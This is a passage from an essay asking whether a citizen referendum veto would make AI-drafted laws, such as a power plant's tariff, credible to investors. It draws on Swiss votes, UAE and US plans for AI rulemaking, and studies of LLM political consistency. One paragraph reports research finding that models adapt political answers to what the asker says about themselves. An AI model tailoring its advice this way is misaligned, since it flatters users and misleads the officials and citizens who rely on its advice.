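Swiss voters accepted only 11% of the 231 initiatives that the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024) counts up to March 2024. But even a small chance of a large tax can have a high expected cost. The tax on a fortune of 200 million francs would have been 75 million, so an owner who put the risk at 11% faced an expected cost to his heirs of more than 8 million.

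Some owners reacted in public well before the vote. Peter Spuhler, who controls the train maker Stadler Rail, said in 2024 that he might have to leave the country. Tax advisers told journalists about clients who had left or had called off a move to Switzerland. These people had an interest in defeating the initiative, and there is no official count of how many families or how much capital left. A study for the federal tax administration by the economist Marius Brülhart estimated that between about three-quarters and nine-tenths of the taxable wealth would escape if the tax passed, but it did not measure departures before the vote.

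The response to an earlier initiative is clearer in the records. The initiative proposed a 20% tax on estates above 2 million francs and would have counted gifts made from the start of 2012 as part of the estate. In the last weeks of 2011, land registries recorded a rush of parents transferring houses to their children. In June 2015, three and a half years after those transfers, 71% of voters rejected the proposal.

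## Would a citizen veto make AI-proposed policy more credible?

The voters in these referendums judged policies that people had written. Researchers who study AI models' political answers mostly use questionnaires and mock votes, in which nobody has money at stake. Any claim about how a citizen veto would affect the credibility of AI-proposed policy is therefore an indirect inference from these two bodies of evidence.

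### How governments draft policy with AI

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates cabinet approved a plan for a system that would link the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and regularly suggest changes. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system should make lawmaking up to 70% faster and turn static laws into "living, responsive regulations".

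The system was still in development in November 2026. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a report in a Dubai newspaper, says the government hopes to offer it to officials, legislators and lawyers in 2027. The software will propose drafts for specialists to review. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), from the state news agency, describes AI as an assistant to legislators, with people making the decision at every critical point. But Emirati citizens have no power to reject a law in a referendum. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* reports a broader target, set in April 2026, of moving half of the federal government's work to AI agents within two years.

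The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's general counsel wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days and was content with rules that were "good enough". The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not yet published it.

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes another American plan, a 2025 proposal by the Department of Government Efficiency, then the administration's cost-cutting team, to rescind half of all existing federal regulations with the help of a language model.

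### Citizens as editors

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason for a citizen veto that is unrelated to investment. In *Republicanism* (1997) and later essays, he argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. The slave of a kind master, for example, is still unfree. A government dominates its citizens in this sense if they can't make it take account of their interests.

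In Pettit's account, elections make citizens the indirect authors of the law, because they choose the people who write it. He wants citizens to be editors as well, with the power to challenge particular decisions. If AI drafts the law, citizens are less directly its authors, so the power to edit matters more. A system that proposed only good laws could still dominate people if nobody could refuse those laws.

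But Pettit relies more on courts, tribunals and ombudsmen as editors than on referendum voters, partly because a majority can dominate a minority. Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the Emirati cabinet, has described something similar. Al Bayan reports her argument that if an AI agent handles trade licence applications, applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision.

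A citizen veto could therefore be worth having even if it did nothing for investors. It could also protect most citizens from the government while leaving the owner of a power plant exposed to the majority.

### Why AI-proposed policy might not last

The power plant's tariff has to last about thirty years, but AI companies replace their leading models every few months and often withdraw the old ones. A new or retrained model may recommend a different tariff. The ministry that operates the system can also rewrite its instructions, for example to put lower bills ahead of new investment. Two officials who describe the same problem in different words may also get different advice.

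Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested how consistently models answer real policy questions. He gave nine leading models the government's own booklets, in all four of Switzerland's national languages, for 48 federal votes held between 2021 and 2026, and required a yes or no answer to each question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 98% of the time, compared with 50% for Mistral's model.

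The figure for GPT-5.4 may overstate its consistency. Its answers in German also matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 votes, and it may have learned many of those results during training. It could be less consistent on a question that no electorate has yet decided.

Smaller differences in wording also affect models' answers. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 versions of a political questionnaire. The phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected where a model appeared to stand. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that models' advice on high-stakes decisions changed when the same odds were described as possible losses instead of gains. The change was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%.

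In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied only what the person asking said about themselves. Across 30,990 responses, six leading models partly adapted their political answers to that person. If this happens in a ministry, the same model could advise a new minister differently from their predecessor. AI drafting would then do little to protect investors from the policy swings that follow elections.

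Other researchers have found more stability. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through multi-stage role-play exercises, and none of their political scores moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that the style of prompting changed some positions but not others. Barmettler cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation in answers and the phrasing less than 2%. On those figures, changing supplier would be a much bigger risk than wording a question badly.

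It is unclear whether successive models are moving in one direction. *POW* (2025) found that most providers' later models were more left-leaning and liberal than their earlier ones. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of models and found six shifts in each direction. Even if the shifts cancel out on average, an investor still faces risk, because individual shifts can be large and her tariff depends on the one model that the ministry adopts next.

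All these researchers measured political opinions or votes, not advice about electricity tariffs. A model's draft would also have to go through officials before becoming law. The measurements are good evidence that AI advice can change for reasons other than changed conditions, but we can't use them to estimate how often such a change would become law.

An AI system could recommend breaking a promise even if its model and instructions never changed. If it recalculates the best tariff for consumers every year, it will recommend a generous one before a plant is built and a cut afterwards. Better software does not remove this time inconsistency, and "living" regulations that always adapt to current conditions are close to the discretion that Kydland and Prescott warned against.

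Frequent reviews make a tariff cut more likely. If each review has a 2% chance of leading to a cut, the chance of a cut over thirty years is 11% with a review every five years and 45% with a yearly review. The investor in the power plant could accept at most 43%. This calculation is rather pessimistic, because a late cut costs the owner less than an early one, and a system that left the tariff alone last year will probably do so again.

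### Before and after people rely on a policy

A citizen veto might let voters reject the tariff before it takes effect, or reject changes to it once the plant is running. Only the power to reject later changes can add commitment.

If the tariff has a 50% chance of being cut later, a vote on whether to adopt it doesn't change that chance, so the investor still won't build the plant. If the investor would have built it anyway, the vote only delays it. Consumers would have gained 20 from the plant, and at a discount rate of 5%, each year of delay reduces the value of that gain by about 1. If citizens instead vote on later changes and block half of the cuts, the investor builds the plant, as happened with the upper chamber.

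A vote on adoption can still moderate policy by catching mistakes, but that doesn't commit anyone to keeping the policy. Voters who have approved a tariff may feel more obliged to keep it, though that is a guess.

Many new policies revise old ones, as the proposal to rescind half of American regulations would. A firm that bought expensive equipment to comply with a rule, and whose competitors must do the same, loses its advantage if the government repeals the rule. A veto over the repeal would protect that firm, but it would also preserve rules that have outlived their purpose. The case for a veto depends on whether people have already spent money in reliance on the status quo.

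Under the least useful design, voters would approve a law once and the system could then adjust it without asking them again. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that under the Emirati plans, feedback on how a law is working could lead to "local adjustments" to existing legislation. Voters with a say only over the original law could delay it but could not stop later adjustments. Congress put itself in a similar position when it passed laws that let the president change tariffs alone.

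AI makes proposals easier to draft, so a government can also try again more easily after a defeat. Suppose voters reject nine out of ten attempts to cut the tariff, and each vote is independent of the last. A government that tries every year has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten years. If a rejected proposal can't return for ten years, the government gets only three attempts during the plant's life, and its chance of success over that whole period is 27%. A citizen veto over AI-drafted changes therefore needs a limit on how often rejected proposals can be resubmitted.

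### Five conditions for credibility

Even a veto over later changes helps investors only if it binds the government, and Berlin's vote on taking over flats did not. AI also creates a new way around a veto. If a law set the tariff at whatever an approved AI system calculates, new instructions to that system would change the tariff without producing any proposal for voters to reject. To be binding, the veto would have to cover changes to the model and its instructions as well as changes to the law.

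The people who hold the veto must also be independent of the proposer. Voters are separate from the government, but they may ask an AI model how to vote. If the system that drafted the proposal recommends a yes vote and 40% of voters follow that advice, five in six of the others must vote no to defeat it.

Consulting a rival company's model may not help voters much. Barmettler found that models from different families agreed with each other on a Swiss election questionnaire slightly more than politicians within a single party did. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that a model may also adapt to the person asking, in which case it would mostly confirm what voters already think. Voters would remain independent of the proposer but learn little about whether the proposal was good.

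An independent electorate will protect a promise only if it wants the promise kept. This condition is hardest to meet for the power plant, because consumers gain 70 if the government breaks its promise. Italian voters were in much the same situation when they removed the guaranteed return on water investments. A promise to millions of voters is safer, as Slovenia's pension vote showed. A household with solar panels can hope for more protection from a citizen veto than a foreign company with a power station can, because many of the household's neighbours may have panels too.

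Investors must also be able to predict what voters will do. Some Slovenians used their vote to punish an unpopular government. Suppose voters reject 90% of tariff cuts when the government is unpopular and 10% when it is popular. With a 50% chance of an attempted cut, the plant's expected return is 126.5 under an unpopular government and 98.5 under a popular one. The average is 112.5, the same as with a chamber that blocks half of the cuts. But an investor who expects the government to stay popular won't build.

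Voters might reject AI proposals simply because a machine wrote them. This would be unfair to good proposals, but it would be predictable and would protect existing policy. Two models in Barmettler's test showed a similar pattern. Grok answered no to 45 of the 48 Swiss proposals and Mistral's model to 40, and the political direction of the proposal made no significant difference. Investors who already have a good tariff could rely on an electorate like that, but not those waiting for a better one.

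The status quo therefore has to be worth keeping. Research on developing countries found that constraints attracted foreign investors only where policy was already friendly to them. AI drafting could make this harder to achieve if governments adopt hurried rules and a veto then protects the mistakes. A trial period before the veto applies would give officials time to correct errors. But cautious investors would wait for the trial to end, so the government would again be trading speed for credibility.

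### If the drafts are usually good

In Besley and Mueller's model of moderation, the benefit of a veto depends heavily on λ, the probability that the government's policy is good. The average government in the earlier example had a λ of 0.5. Suppose AI raises it to 0.9. As before, a good policy produces 4% growth, a bad one −2%, and the default 1%.

Without a veto, average growth is 3.4% and the variance is 3.24. The table compares these figures with the results under two kinds of electorate. An undiscerning electorate intervenes half the time, whatever a policy's quality. A discerning one intervenes against 10% of good policies (φH = 0.1) and 80% of bad ones (φL = 0.8).

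| Veto | Average growth | Variance if the veto dilutes every policy | Variance if voters accept or reject policies whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40% | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Undiscerning | 2.20% | 0.81 | 3.06 |
| Discerning | 3.37% | 0.98 | 1.85 |

The last column is closer to a referendum, where voters can't amend the proposal. In that column, the country with the undiscerning electorate loses more than a third of its growth, and the growth that remains is hardly any steadier. Swiss experience falls between the two variance columns, because parliament softens many bills to avoid a challenge.

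Even the discerning electorate slightly lowers average growth. With the default halfway between the good and bad outcomes, a veto raises the average only if

φL / φH > λ / (1 − λ)

The better the AI's proposals are, the harder it is for voters to improve on them with a veto. When λ is 0.5, the veto helps if voters are more likely to block a bad policy than a good one. When λ is 0.9, they must be more than nine times as likely to block the bad one, and the discerning electorate is only eight times as likely. When λ is 0.99, they must be more than 99 times as likely.

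This result assumes that the AI's mistakes are no worse than anyone else's. If a bad policy instead cuts income by 20%, average growth is 1.6% without a veto, about 3% if the discerning electorate holds a veto, and 1.3% if an undiscerning one does. The case for a veto is therefore strongest when AI proposals are usually good but occasionally disastrous and voters can recognise the disasters.

Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. If officials can't explain the reasoning behind a rule, voters will find it harder to tell a mistake from a sensible but unfamiliar idea.

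### When both drafting and the world speed up

A citizen veto adds time between policy revisions. The earlier formula, *d*²*T*²/3, gives the average squared gap between actual and ideal policy, where *d* is how far the ideal policy moves each year and *T* is the number of years between revisions. Suppose officials need two years to draft a revision, and a vote adds another year. If AI cuts drafting time by 70%, which is the Emirati government's target and not a measured result, drafting takes 0.6 years. The table shows the average squared gap for these drafting and voting times.

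| Who drafts, and whether there is a vote | Years between revisions | Gap if the ideal moves by 2 a year | Gap if it moves by 4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, no vote | 2.0 | 5.3 | 21.3 |
| Officials, with a vote | 3.0 | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| AI, no vote | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| AI, with a vote | 1.6 | 3.4 | 13.7 |

At a given speed of change, AI drafting with a citizen vote keeps policy closer to the ideal than officials do without a vote. A government could therefore use some of the time AI saves to put proposals to its citizens.

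The vote also causes a much larger share of the remaining delay when AI writes the drafts. It multiplies the gap by seven, compared with roughly doubling it, from 5.3 to 12, when officials write them. If AI also makes the economy change twice as fast, the gap with AI drafting and a vote is 13.7, well above the 5.3 with officials drafting and no vote in the slower economy.

These figures assume that every revision goes to a vote. Under an optional referendum most revisions would not, but the number of votes could still grow. Swiss voters decided on 17 of the 224 acts open to challenge between 2019 and 2023. If lawmaking took 70% less time and parliament used the time saved to pass more acts, it could pass nearly 750 in the same period. At the same rate of challenge, voters would face about 57 referendums, or 14 a year instead of four. They would have less time to study each one, so they would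 probably become less discerning.

### Other ways to make AI-proposed policy credible

A government could commit to one version of a model and publish it with its instructions. Investors could then run the model themselves to see what it would recommend if, say, the price of fuel halved. This removes the risk that the model will be replaced unexpectedly, and it works best with a model that anyone can download, because no company can withdraw it. But the government would be stuck with the model's errors even after better models appeared. And unless the instructions require the model to honour past promises, investors might only learn that it will recommend a cut as soon as the plant is built.

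A notice period lets the owner keep the promised tariff for some years after the government announces a cut. If the plant earns its return evenly over thirty years and there is a 50% chance of a cut straight after construction, the investor needs a little over four years' notice to break even. The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested would not be enough.

Compensation is more precise than a veto. If the government must repay the owner's full loss of 70, consumers gain nothing from a broken promise, so the temptation to break it disappears. The government can still change the tariff when a change is worth more than 70 to the public. Under a veto, voters would have to distinguish between these two cases themselves.

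| Protection, with a 50% chance of an attempted cut | Owner's return after a cut | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 95 (not built) |
| Two years' notice | 64.7 | 97.3 (not built) |
| Ten years' notice | 83.3 | 106.7 (built) |
| Compensation for half of the loss | 95 | 112.5 (built) |
| Compensation for the whole loss | 130 | 130 (built) |
| Citizen veto that stops half of the cuts | 60 | 112.5 (built) |

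Compensation also has drawbacks. It encourages people to invest in projects that the government ought to stop, just as the promise of levees encourages people to build on a flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example. It also makes a bad rule expensive to repeal. And a government in trouble may refuse to pay, as Argentina's did when it broke its promises to savers.

Compensation and notice periods therefore need courts to enforce them. Courts can also stop some reversals directly. As ProPublica notes, American law requires agencies to base their rules on reasoned decision-making, so a judge could strike down a reversal that rests on reasons an AI model made up. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports former federal officials' warning that courts may overturn actions that involved AI.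 The warning applies equally to the original rule, so an investor who relies on an AI-drafted regulation risks having a court cancel it because of how the agency wrote it.

A right to compensation that independent courts enforce looks better than a citizen veto for the owner of a single large plant, because it doesn't depend on her customers' goodwill. It does much less for Pettit's purpose, because a payment will not satisfy people who object to being governed by rules they can't refuse.

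### The case for each answer

One argument that the veto would add credibility is that AI advice changes easily. A ministry can replace a model or rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, but it can't replace the electorate. If a referendum could block any change to a policy that people rely on, a new model's different advice would not be enough to alter the law. The veto need not be strong, because stopping even a small share of attempted cuts can be enough for the plant to go ahead. Policy could still adapt faster than it does today, because AI saves so much drafting time.

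The argument against a veto is that an investor's greatest risk comes when voters would gain from breaking the promise made to her, not from changeable software. Voters would block many harmless updates but approve the one cut that matters to her, and they would become less careful as the number of votes grew. If nine in ten AI proposals are good, many of those they blocked would have been worth adopting.

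Whether a citizen veto makes an AI-proposed policy more credible depends mostly on who benefits from the promise. A veto over later changes could plausibly add credibility when the policy promises pensions, or subsidies that millions of households plan around. If the policy instead promises a tariff to a foreign-owned power plant that sells electricity to the voters, a veto would probably make the policy harder to change without making the tariff much safer.
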